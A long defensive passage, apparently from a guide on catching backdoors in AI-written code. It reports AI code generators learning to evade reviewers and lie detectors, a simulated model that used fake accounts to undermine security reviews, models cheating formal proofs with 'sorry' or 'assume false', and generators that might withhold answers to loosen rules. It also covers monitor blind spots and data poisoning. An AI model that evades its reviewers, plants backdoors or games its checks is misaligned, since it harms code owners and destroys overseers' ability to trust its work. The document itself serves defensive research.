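*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) provides the clearest evidence of how far this can go, though it studies lies rather than code. It reports on language models trained against a detector of deceptive answers. One training method, GRPO, has the model write new answers throughout training and rewards the better ones. When the detector's recall was below about 70%, the model trained this way gave deceptive answers to the overwhelming majority of questions and nearly always escaped the detector used in training. Deception rose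 much less with DPO, which trains the model on ranked pairs of answers. GRPO may do worse because the model can keep trying new answers until some get past the detector.

The 70% threshold may not apply to code, but many reviewers fall below it on some kinds of backdoor. The best models in Quesma's test found only about half of the backdoors in compiled programs. A developer who trained a code generator on such a reviewer's scores could end up with a generator that is good at evading the reviewer.

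To notice when a code generator has adapted to its reviewer, the operator needs a second reviewer that has never influenced the generator's training. If the reviewer used in training flags 10% of the code changes from the generator's old version and 2% of those from its new version, while the independent reviewer flags 10% of both, the new version has probably learned what the first reviewer misses.

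### Why OpenAI separates its training checker from its shipped reviewer

OpenAI uses one automatic checker while it trains its code-generating models and gives engineers a different reviewer. Many false alarms are acceptable from the training checker because no engineer has to read them. It can also use extra information about the task to check whether the code follows precise instructions, without guessing what the developer wanted. The engineers' reviewer works on real projects with incomplete specifications and changing conventions. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it has to avoid claiming too much about the developer's intentions and earn engineers' trust.

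They argued that a single checker could fail at both jobs. A generator trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may pick up habits that frustrate users, such as writing overly cautious or stylised code. These arguments are mainly about usefulness, but keeping the training checker separate from the shipped reviewer also helps with security. If the generator has never received a score from the shipped reviewer, training has put less pressure on it to write code that this reviewer misses.

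Trębacz said in her talk that using the same model to write and review code creates a risk that the model will evade the reviewer by default. The checker used in training and the deployed reviewer may also miss the same things, and then a generator that learns to evade one will evade the other.

### Comparing model-written code with human-written code

OpenAI watches for a generator that games its checks. Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer reports something useful on pull requests by Codex and on human-written ones. If Codex had learned to hide its faults, useful findings should become rarer on its code while staying level on human code. So far the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can measure this gaming cleanly, and that other differences between the two groups of pull requests bias the comparison.

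The number of useful findings depends on how many faults the code contains as well as on the reviewer's recall. Suppose that people and the generator each submit 1,000 pull requests, and that each set has 500 ordinary faults, of which the reviewer finds 60%. The table shows what could happen next:

| Change in the generator's 1,000 pull requests | Faults | Recall | Useful findings |
|---|---|---|---|
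| None | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| It makes fewer mistakes | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| It makes more mistakes and hides them better | 750 | 40% | 300 |
| It adds 5 backdoors, and the reviewer misses them all | 505 | 59% | 300 |

The comparison would raise a false alarm in the second row and miss the problem in the third and fourth. Even if the reviewer had found all five backdoors, the count would have risen only to 305, too small a change to distinguish from ordinary variation. The proxy can therefore detect a broad decline in the reviewer's usefulness, but not a generator that only occasionally plants a backdoor.

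The standard set by the human-written group also changes over time. As more engineers write code with AI help, faults that the generator has learned to hide may appear in both groups, shrinking the gap between them.

OpenAI also tracks how many merged pull requests later need a repair, and this number has fallen. Ordinary bugs eventually cause trouble, so the fall suggests that fewer of them are being merged, but a dormant backdoor would not show up in this figure. Trębacz warned that relying on such measures could lead the company to prioritise what it can measure over the worst that could happen.

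### A generator that reasons about the reviewer

A generator can adapt without new training if it predicts that a reviewer will read its code. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, which only makes sense for a system that factors in reviewers.

An operator can test whether a generator adapts to its reviewer by giving it the same tasks several times and changing only what it is told about the review. In some runs it is told that a careful reviewer will check the code, and in others that nobody will. If malicious code appears only when the generator expects no check, the prospect of review has been deterring it. If malicious code appears in both cases but takes different forms, the generator is adjusting what it plants to the reviewer. A generator that recognises the experiment may behave well in every run, so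 finding no malicious code is weaker evidence than finding some.

Deterrence can work with surprisingly low recall. Suppose the generator gains something if a backdoor gets through and loses something if the reviewer catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the attempt is worth:

(1 − *p*) × gain − *p* × loss

This is negative, and a calculating generator will not try, when:

*p* > gain / (gain + loss)

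If a generator gains 1 from an undetected backdoor and loses 9 from a detected one, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. A reviewer that catches 30% of backdoors would easily do so.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the generator loses when it is caught. If the owner only rejects the pull request and asks for another, the generator loses almost nothing and the threshold approaches 100%. The generator also has little to lose if it expects its owner to replace it soon whatever it does. An owner therefore strengthens deterrence by deciding in advance how to respond to a confirmed backdoor, such as by withdrawing the generator from use, and by following through.

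The relevant *p* is the generator's own estimate of the chance that the attack it would choose gets caught, which may be far below the reviewer's average recall. A reviewer that catches 80% of backdoors overall but only 5% of one kind does not deter a generator that knows about this weakness. Deterrence also fails against a system that doesn't weigh consequences. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had acted recklessly in its hacking exercise, and a reckless generator may plant a backdoor even when the likely loss is large.

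### Catching the author and stopping the code

If the generator makes repeated attempts, even a weak reviewer will probably expose it. In the earlier example, a reviewer with an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten backdoors missed all ten only about 3% of the time.

The chance that the reviewer blocks all ten backdoors is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. On average, seven of the ten get through. In nearly every case, the owner learns that the generator is planting backdoors but also has at least one in the codebase.

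A reviewer can expose a malicious generator by catching one backdoor, because a single confirmed backdoor is a reason to suspect everything else the generator wrote. Keeping the malicious code out requires catching every backdoor. If the generator writes ten, the reviewer would have to catch 93% of backdoors for an even chance of blocking all ten, and 99.9% for a 99% chance.

If the owner withdraws the generator at the first detection, about 2.3 backdoors get through on average instead of seven. This assumes that the attempts come one at a time and that the reviewer reads each before the next. The backdoors that got through before the detection are already in the code, and the detection doesn't reveal where they are.

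These figures assume that each attempt is a fresh draw, but a reviewer with a blind spot will miss the same kind of backdoor every time. Suppose its 30% recall means that it always catches 30% of the possible kinds and never catches the other 70%. A generator that picks one kind at random and uses it ten times will either fail every time or succeed every time:

| Ten attempts at 30% average recall | Escapes all notice | All ten blocked | Backdoors that get through, on average |
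|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 3% | 6 in a million | 7 |
| One kind, chosen at random and repeated | 70% | 30% | 7 |
| One kind that the generator knows the reviewer misses | 100% | 0% | 10 |

Repetition raises the chance of blocking everything from almost nothing to 30%. It also raises the chance that the owner never finds out, from 3% to 70%. The real figures for most reviewers probably lie between the first two rows and move towards the third as the generator learns about the reviewer. Running a reviewer several times on each planted backdoor shows which row applies. Claude Opus 4.6 caught some of Quesma's backdoors every time and never caught others, which is much closer to the second row than to the first.

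### Outside attackers and poisoned training data

Outsiders can attack a codebase indirectly through *data poisoning*, which means publishing harmful examples where developers collect training data. A generator that learns from these examples writes insecure code when a certain cue appears and behaves normally otherwise.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing tools find such examples. CodeQL, a widely used program that checks code against fixed rules, missed 53% of the poisoned files from the simplest attack and between 83% and 100% of those from five later attacks that disguised the harmful code. A language model that inspected the files missed 62% to 89%, depending on the attack. An operator who relied on either tool might see fewer alarms as attackers moved to the disguised forms, and could mistake this for fewer attacks.

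Gao and colleagues built a tool called CodeTracer for the stage after detection fails. It starts from one harmful piece of code that a user has reported, and works back to the training files that taught the generator to write it:

1. A language model summarises the unsafe behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names.
2. A search program picks the 500 training files whose code is most similar to the reported code.
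3. A language model compares each of the 500 with the summary and decides whether it behaves in the same unsafe way.

In most tests, 20 poisoned files were mixed in with 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it identified reduced the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. Tracing one report took 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

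Gao and colleagues also tested two attacks by someone who knows how CodeTracer works. CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files when the attack targeted its search and 2% when the attack targeted the model that judges the candidates. The researchers reported these results for only one of the three kinds of insecure code.

CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate that rounds to zero. But in the tests with 20 poisoned files, this meant that more than half of the files it flagged were clean. An investigator could manage this, with fewer than 100 files to read, but automatic deletion would remove more clean files than poisoned ones.

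Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* cautions that all three kinds of insecure code are common in ordinary software, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files in the test set include code that resembles the poisoned kind. The article also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the summary and judges the candidates by default, so one misunderstanding could affect two of the three steps.

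An attacker could also submit a false report to make the developer remove useful training data, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person screen the reports. CodeTracer needs a true report, so it helps only after somebody has caught the generator at least once. Finding the cause can still prevent the next version from learning the same behaviour. Removing the behaviour after a model has learned it is harder. Roesner and Kohno found that coding agents kept an insecure habit through further rounds on clean tasks.

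### How reviewers learn from planted faults

Reviewers can adapt too. Developers usually plant faults in the training code so they know what a reviewer should find. Ordinary AI-written code is poor training material, because much of it has no serious fault and people often can't tell whether a reviewer's comment is right.

OpenAI used this approach for an early reviewer called CriticGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors could run a reviewing model on their work and were told to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs noticeably harder to find. OpenAI updated the reviewing model twice during the project, so the contractors later had to check their bugs against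 an early version of CriticGPT.

The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward when training CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's review to a contractor's 63% of the time. Versions of CriticGPT trained without planted bugs did much worse.

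CriticGPT also reported more imaginary and trivial problems than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Models that invented more problems also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list of reported problems is more likely to include a real one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews deleted many of its comments. The edited reviews had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own and caught a similar number of bugs.

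Three other findings matter for a reviewer that faces an adapting opponent:

- **Training on planted faults narrowed what CriticGPT reported.** It learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A generator could find an opening wherever the people planting the faults had not thought to look.
- **A yes-or-no verdict and a written review can disagree.** OpenAI trained other models only to say whether someone had tampered with the code. On the 10% of cases where the largest of these was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT-style reviewers still described the bug about 54% of the time.
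- **Reviews gave no significant help with hard competition problems.** The researchers had generated many candidate solutions to each problem, and suspected that the reviewer failed because far more computing had gone into the solutions than into the reviews. An attacker who tries many versions of a backdoor may gain a similar advantage.

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code, typically a few hundred tokens long, and couldn't explore a codebase. The planted bugs were also more severe than the ones ChatGPT makes naturally, and harder for people to find. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs instead, which might produce bugs closer to those that models make naturally.

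### Training the attacker and the reviewer together

Several research groups have since done this. In *ATGen* (2025), one model writes tests and another supplies faulty code that passes them. As the tests improve, the faults have to become subtler, whereas a fixed collection of faulty programs would stop teaching the test writer anything new. The paper also warns that training on artificial faults can teach a model to recognise those rather than real ones. *BlueCodeAgent* (2025) uses automated attacks to collect examples for a system that detects risky code, and keeps some back for testing.

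*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study by AWS researchers, has the most detailed results. The attacker has to complete a programming task while hiding a known type of vulnerability in the change. It gets no reward unless the program builds, passes its tests and does the task, and a real exploit works against it in an isolated environment. The attacker's reward rises as the reviewers' confidence in the right answer falls. The attacker also writes harmless changes, so a reviewer can't succeed just by recognising its style.

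A single attacker and reviewer tended to settle into one strategy and stop learning. Pahwa and colleagues therefore trained four of each and regularly replaced the weakest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a reviewer that guesses:

| How the reviewer learned | Application used in training | Four unfamiliar applications |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Fixed security examples | 74.0% | 59.3% |
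| One attacker and one reviewer | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four attackers and four reviewers | 87.0% | 64.8% |

Joint training helped. The reviewer, a small model, scored 64.8% on unfamiliar applications, compared with 60.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 using notes that it could revise. But the reviewer lost most of its advantage over guessing on unfamiliar code, and adding six applications and more types of vulnerability to the training raised its score only to 67.6%. Anyone who buys a reviewer trained this way should test it on their own codebase before trusting the supplier's figures.

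The attacker also had to keep learning. A reviewer trained against an attacker that never changed reached 60.8%, little better than one trained on fixed examples.

The study shows why an operator can't follow this kind of contest by watching the latest results. The attacker's success rate against the reviewers at each stage stayed at about 14%, even though both sides were improving. Its success rate against the original reviewers rose from 19% to 37%, and the reviewers' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. The reviewer's training score was no better a guide, because it also kept rising when the attacker had stopped improving.

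Even on the familiar application, false alarms would be a burden. The reviewer caught 84% of harmful changes and flagged 10% of harmless ones, so if one change in 100 were harmful, only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Pahwa and colleagues also fixed the types of vulnerability before training began. The attacker learned new ways to hide them but could not invent a new type, and the tests left out attacks spread over several commits. Such training would not cover the exemption for card 40417 unless somebody had included unauthorised exemptions as a type and written an exploit test for them.

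### Withheld verdicts, fresh tests and repeat reviews

An owner can slow the generator's adaptation by limiting what it learns from the reviewer. The generator needs reports of ordinary bugs so it can fix them, so withholding all the reviewer's findings would waste much of the value of review. Suspicions of planted code, suspicion scores and the reviewer's instructions can go only to the security team. The owner should also keep these verdicts out of the generator's training data, and set aside at least one reviewer that is never used to decide what the generator is trained on.

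Outside submitters always learn whether their change was accepted, so each attempt gives them a little information. The operator can catalog rejected changes by their intended effect, so that a new variation is recognizable as a repeat even when it comes from a different account.

Planted backdoors also become less useful as tests once a generator has trained on them, so each new generator requires new ones. The generator can write half of these with access to the reviewer's instructions and half without. If the reviewer catches 80% of the backdoors written without access but only 40% of those written with it, the reviewer depends heavily on its instructions staying secret, and the owner should plan for the 40% figure. The old backdoors are still worth running as a separate test, because a reviewer updated to catch new attacks may stop reporting old ones.

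Code that passed an earlier review needs another when a better reviewer becomes available or when anyone confirms a backdoor by the same generator. A backdoor can lie dormant for years, so even a late review may find it before it does any harm. The same reviewer will mostly miss the same backdoors again, and even a better one is unlikely to find them all. If seven backdoors got through and the new reviewer has an independent 50% chance of finding each, it will find all seven less than 1% of the time and miss three or four on average. The search should begin with the code that could do the most damage and with earlier changes that resemble any confirmed backdoor, since the generator may have used the same idea before.

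## Deciding what to do with code that review cannot clear

A reviewer can report malicious behaviour and supply a witness, report that it found nothing, or report that it can't tell.

If there is a witness, a person reruns it in isolation. If it reproduces the behaviour and the owner never asked for that behaviour, the owner rejects the whole change, even if every other reviewer passed it. Asking the generator to delete only the flagged lines would be a mistake, because the same system wrote the rest of the change.

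When the reviewer finds nothing, the right response depends on its recall and on what the code can affect. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted malicious code, a clean review is probably enough for a page that displays a library's opening hours, but the library's login system should still get a further check.

When the reviewer can't tell whether code is malicious, the merge has to stop. Otherwise, a code-generating AI can get malicious code past the reviewer by writing it obscurely. The owner can ask for plainer code, demand a proof, build a second version, or confine the code while it runs. Asking for plainer code takes the least work. Confinement is the last resort because someone has to maintain it for as long as the code is in use, and because it limits the harm without settling whether the code is malicious.

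### Plainer code, and fewer ways to write it

An owner who sends back any code that isn't obviously fine needs a rule that the AI writing the code can follow. The rule could ban code that a program builds from text as it runs, constants with no stated source, and outside packages that duplicate the language's standard library.

*How to safely use an optimizer*, an online post, considers powerful AI systems that deliver what people ask for but may choose their outputs for purposes of their own. It proposes adding a randomly chosen requirement to the request. The post assumes that dangerous outputs are rare among those that meet the original request. If so, a random requirement that excludes nearly all outputs will probably exclude every dangerous one and still leave some that meet the request.

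Suppose there are *s* acceptable programs, *d* of them are dangerous, and each program has one chance in *m* of satisfying the rule. Then:

- the chance that any dangerous program satisfies the rule is at most *d*/*m*
- the chance that no acceptable program satisfies it is at most *m*/*s*

If there are a trillion acceptable programs, a thousand of them dangerous, and one program in ten million satisfies a rule, then about 100,000 acceptable programs satisfy it. The chance that at least one of these is dangerous is at most 1 in 10,000.

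The rule in the post uses a randomly chosen hash function and accepts only outputs whose hash has a particular value. Adding a comment or renaming a variable changes a program's hash, so a generator could keep making such changes to a backdoored program until it satisfied the rule. To prevent this, the owner would have to put every program into a standard form, with no comments and with standard names, before hashing it.

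In the discussion under the post, a commenter considered rules about the code's structure instead, such as requiring one part of a compiler to use only three of the processor's registers (its small storage slots) and another to declare all its variables at the top. The commenter was worried about backdoors that need a combination of one particular implementation, a compiler bug and a hardware timing fault. The post's author replied that such backdoors should be very rare among valid implementations, which makes them a good target for the method.

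The main difficulty is choosing *m*, since nobody knows *d* or *s*. If the rule is too strict, the generator returns nothing and the owner will want to relax it. The post warns that a deceptive system could withhold an acceptable answer until the rule is loose enough to admit a dangerous one, and suggests giving the same task to several systems and comparing the results. Likewise, if a generator responds that it can't write a simple login page under an ordinary rule requiring plain code, the owner should try another generator before relaxing the rule.

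Another commenter rejected the assumption that dangerous outputs are rare, arguing that most ways of building a system are insecure because security takes deliberate work and a single omission undoes it. For example, a plan for setting up a database might leave out changing the default password. The author replied that people can handle ordinary accidents in the usual ways, and that removing a hostile planner from the problem is still valuable.

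The objection implies that, in code review, random restrictions could help against a backdoor that depends on a rare coincidence, but not against a missing check. If one in ten acceptable versions of the library's fine function does not reject a negative number of days, about one in ten of the versions that satisfy a random rule will not reject it either. The post supports the use against backdoors only with a mathematical argument, not an experiment.

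### Proving what the code does

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. A *proof* is a series of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification on every input. A *proof checker* is a program that confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the specification could be:

```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
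    in_order (sort xs) ∧ same_items (sort xs) xs
```

This means that for every list `xs`, the output is in order and (∧) contains the same numbers as the input. Suppose the function inserts the numbers one at a time into their places in a new list. The proof starts with an empty list, which is in order. It then shows that inserting a number in the right place keeps the list in order and adds only that number. Repeating this step covers lists of every length.

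Both halves of the specification are necessary. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies `in_order`, because an empty list is in order. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) checked some of its specifications this way, dropping one clause at a time and showing that each omission allowed unwanted behaviour.

A proof that code meets its specification covers every possible trigger, so nobody has to find the trigger. The specification for the library's staff login could be that `valid_code` returns true only for codes the library has issued. The version with the planted pass code breaks that rule for one code in 18 billion billion, so there is no valid proof that it meets the specification. The generator has to supply the proof, and changes without one are rejected.

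In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposed that people write the specification and an AI system write both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. People could then use software too long for anyone to read, because a proof is far easier to check than to find. Tegmark said that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python.

That figure doesn't cover every verification tool. Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, checks finished proofs with a small central program. Dafny and Verus (an extension of the language Rust) leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, a far larger program for the owner to trust.

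Even a valid proof of correct output leaves several openings for malicious code:

- **Timing.** A login function that compares a code digit by digit and stops at the first mismatch gives correct answers. But its running time reveals how many digits were right, so an outsider can guess the code one digit at a time.
- **Network access.** A function can return a perfectly sorted list and also send a copy to an outside address, unless the language or the specification forbids it.
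- **A weak specification.** "The fine is never more than 500 pence" is true of the fine function with the exemption for card 40417.
- **A wrong specification.** "The fine is ten pence a day, up to 500 pence" rules out the exemption, but it requires a credit of 300 pence for a book returned minus 30 days late. A proof would certify the vulnerability as correct.
- **The compiled program.** A proof about source code doesn't cover what an altered compiler adds, as in Thompson's attack.

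### How much models can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models thousands of specifications and asked for code with proofs, a task they call *vericoding*. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. Between them, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

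The Lean figure is already out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications. With the original method, which allowed up to five attempts and no separate reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. When Yao let it reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of proven results, it solved 60.3% within 10 model calls and 95.0% within 50. Yao concluded that models have effectively saturated this benchmark.

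Scores are lower on harder programs. Zhao and colleagues tested 77 textbook algorithms, many of which need reasoning about a whole data structure at once. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean.

Whole codebases are harder still. Ye, Lou and colleagues collected 43 codebases for *Vero* (2026), with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 codebases within 90 minutes each. The next best, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues gave no credit for partly finished codebases, since the code may violate any specification that remains unproven. GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of code per codebase and more than 1,000 lines of proof, which nobody needs to read but which cost money to produce.

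Proving properties of existing code has also advanced quickly. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that its system, using Claude Opus 5, completed all 100 proofs in a test drawn from real Lean projects, but only 89 passed a stricter rule about which axioms (statements accepted without proof) they could use. The software around the model also mattered. At the same low reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 100 proofs in one coding environment and at most 70 in another.

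Models sometimes cheat on proofs, which is a concern for anyone relying on proofs to check code from a hostile generator. Lean lets a programmer write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Dafny accepts `assume false`, which makes any later claim provable. In Zhao and colleagues' test, 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny programs passed the verifier. The share fell to 40% after another model filtered out programs that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the task required. Bursuc and colleagues checked for such tricks automatically. They also checked whether programs commented out their own specifications, but no model tried this.

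Ye and colleagues' safeguards are a sensible minimum for an owner. They started with a fresh copy of the project and added only the parts the model was allowed to write, so the model couldn't alter the specifications. They also allowed only axioms from a fixed list and checked the model's definitions for anything that would make a proof trivial.

### Who writes the specification

Wentworth, who disputed that checking is easier than generating, also doubted that proofs would help someone who outsources programming. A verification tool can in principle show that a contractor's code does what the customer wants and has no security holes, but he argued that stating what the customer wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. Customers often don't know exactly what they want, and he expected security experts to distrust the assumptions behind the verification.

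The amount of work needed to write a specification depends on the software. Two short clauses specify any sorting program, however long or fast it is. A library's lending system needs a longer specification, because someone has to decide what happens when a book is lost, a borrower dies or a branch closes for a week. In *Vero*, each function needed between three and four specifications on average.

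An owner who mainly fears planted code can avoid some of this work by specifying only what must never happen. The library's rules might be that only staff can waive a fine and only the mailing program can send out borrowers' details. A proof that the code follows these rules would exclude the exemption for card 40417, but ordinary bugs could remain, and the owner would still have to think of the right rules.

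Specifications also contain mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. Ye and colleagues let models submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the project's own reference code violated it. This exposed several errors that manual review had missed. The method can't show that a specification is complete or means what its author intended. The code generator should therefore not write the specification, since it could leave a gap that lets its malicious code pass.

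*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a post that argues for using formal methods to audit untrusted AI systems, concedes that code may satisfy every stated safety rule and still be dangerous in a way nobody specified. It also warns that a capable system might attack the verifier. The post's author and a colleague have begun searching Lean for flaws that would let it accept a proof of a false statement. The post calls formal specification extremely difficult even for experts, and says the programme is unlikely to work until specification becomes easier.

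Better tools can help even though, as one reader pointed out, they only move the difficulty from the code to its specification. A checker can verify that code follows from a specification, but not that the specification describes what people need. Moving the difficulty still helps because a person may be able to read one page of specification when nobody can read 50,000 lines of code.

### Building the program a second time

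If nobody can write a good specification, the owner can have a second AI system write the same program. The second system should come from a different developer and work from the owner's original request without seeing the first version. The owner then runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates every difference. A second version of the fine function would almost certainly lack the exemption, so the two would give different results only for card 40417.

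The comparison reveals the planted code only if someone tries the card that triggers it. A computer can try all 100,000 possible card numbers in moments, but it can't try every 64-bit pass code. With codes that long, the owner would do better to keep both versions running and refuse any login on which they disagree. The planted code would then fail when its author first used it, and the disagreement would reveal the trigger. This doubles the running cost and works only where each request has a single correct answer.

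Both ways of comparing assume that the two versions don't share a fault. That assumption is reasonable for an arbitrary card number but not for a common oversight. Two models could easily both omit a check that rejects a negative number of days, and two programs that rely on the same outside package share any fault in it.

*Diverse double-compiling*, the test for an altered compiler, also builds something twice, but it requires an exact match. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2005) presented it as a practical way to detect Thompson's attack. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final file with the suspect byte by byte.

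The method works because the first result and an untampered suspect compiler are two translations of the same source. Their machine code differs, but they do the same thing, so they should produce identical files when they compile that source. If the suspect built itself from that source without adding anything, the final file will match it. If the suspect adds a backdoor whenever it compiles itself, the final file will differ from it and have no backdoor, because the first result lacks the code that inserts one.

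The test requires repeatable compilation, so a compiler that writes the current time into its output would never match. The unrelated compiler may be slow or have other faults, as long as it doesn't share the backdoor and compiles this source correctly. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, so a reviewer still has to read the source.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) added a formal proof and demonstrations on three compilers, including the widely used GCC. When the dissertation appeared, Gadi Evron (2009) remarked on a mailing list that the problem continues beyond the compiler, up and down the chain, until people take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" could reasonably cover other components. An owner whose code generator also maintains the build tools has good reason to use that wider meaning.

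### Running uncleared code in confinement

In a sandbox, the owner starts by allowing the program nothing and adds only what it needs. The fine function needs two numbers and returns one, so it can run with no network, files or clock. A separate check can reject any fine below zero or above 500 pence. The table shows what this would and wouldn't prevent:

| Planted behaviour | Result in the sandbox |
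|---|---|
| Send borrowers' records to an outside address | Fails, because the function can reach neither the records nor the network |
| Delete the lending database | Fails, because the function can't open it |
| Start misbehaving on a certain date | Fails, because the function can't read the date |
| Pay out money for a negative number of days | The outer check rejects the result |
| Waive the fine for card 40417 | Still works, because zero is a permitted fine |

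A sandbox can't stop a program from causing harm through the task it is allowed to do. A sandboxed program that ranks job applications can still put the wrong person first. It can also hide information in its output, or write a file that attacks whichever program opens it next. Sandboxing works best for code with a narrow task whose results are easy to check.

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* points out that several harmless-looking tools may together give an AI agent abilities that nobody meant to grant. For example, an agent that can read files with one tool and fetch web pages with another can leak a file by putting its contents into the address it requests. The post therefore lists sandboxes that can withstand attack as an open research problem, and calls for people and AI agents to attack them so that engineers can fix the flaws.

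Simple configuration mistakes are a more immediate danger. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, although a connection was open. Before running uncleared code, the owner should run a harmless program in the same sandbox and confirm that it can't reach an outside server or read a file it shouldn't.

### A worked triage

Suppose that the library asks its code generator to email borrowers three days before a book is due. The request says that the outside mail service should receive the borrower's email address and the book's title. The pull request contains this function, where `duekit` is a new outside package:

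```
def remind(borrower, book):
    when = duekit.days_before(book.due, 3)
    send_later(MAIL_SERVICE, when, {
        "email": borrower.email,
        "title": book.title,
        "card": borrower.card_number,
    })
```

It also adds a test file with a long block of encoded text, described as sample borrowers. The reviewer reads everything, runs the function against a fake mail server, and reports:

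| Part of the change | Reviewer's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The package `duekit` | Can't tell | 14,000 lines and one compiled file |
| The network call | Unrequested behaviour, with a witness | The captured message contains the card number |
| The test file | Can't tell | It decodes the text with a routine that can also run instructions |

Many projects run new tests and install new packages within seconds of a submission, before anyone has read a report. The library's engineer pauses this automatic build until there is a decision on the test file and the package.

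The engineer should send back the test file, because sample borrowers don't need encoding, and ask for the same data as a plain table of invented names and dates. The generator can produce this in a minute, and anyone can read it. If the plain table does everything the test needs, the engineer can delete the encoded version, and a security specialist can decode the old block in a sandbox, without running it, to see what it contained.

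**The package can be removed.** The new function uses `duekit` only to subtract three days from a date, which takes one line with Python's standard library. Replacing it removes 14,000 lines from the review. The replacement is also easy to specify and test, since the reminder date must be exactly three days before the due date.

If the library needed the package, the engineer would pin its exact version, rebuild it from its public source and compare the result with the published file. The engineer would need to explain any differences. In 2024, attackers hid a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils, and the script that activated it was in the published release files but not in the public source repository. A match wouldn't show that the source itself was safe, so the engineer would still run the package in a sandbox.

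The feature can't work without the network call, so some form of the call has to stay. The witness shows that the card number leaves the library, but not why. The mail service might use it to avoid duplicate messages, or the generator might have been collecting card numbers for someone. The engineer removes the card number from the call and checks that reminders still arrive. The engineer then asks library staff whether anyone wanted the number included, and searches the generator's earlier changes for code that sends out other data nobody asked it to send.

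The remaining call goes into a small separate program. It receives only an email address, a title and a date, can contact only the mail service, and can send at most 500 messages a day. The library merges the new version after a fresh review. The mail service will still learn who borrows what, because the library asked for that. A fault in the program could also still send 500 people the wrong reminder.
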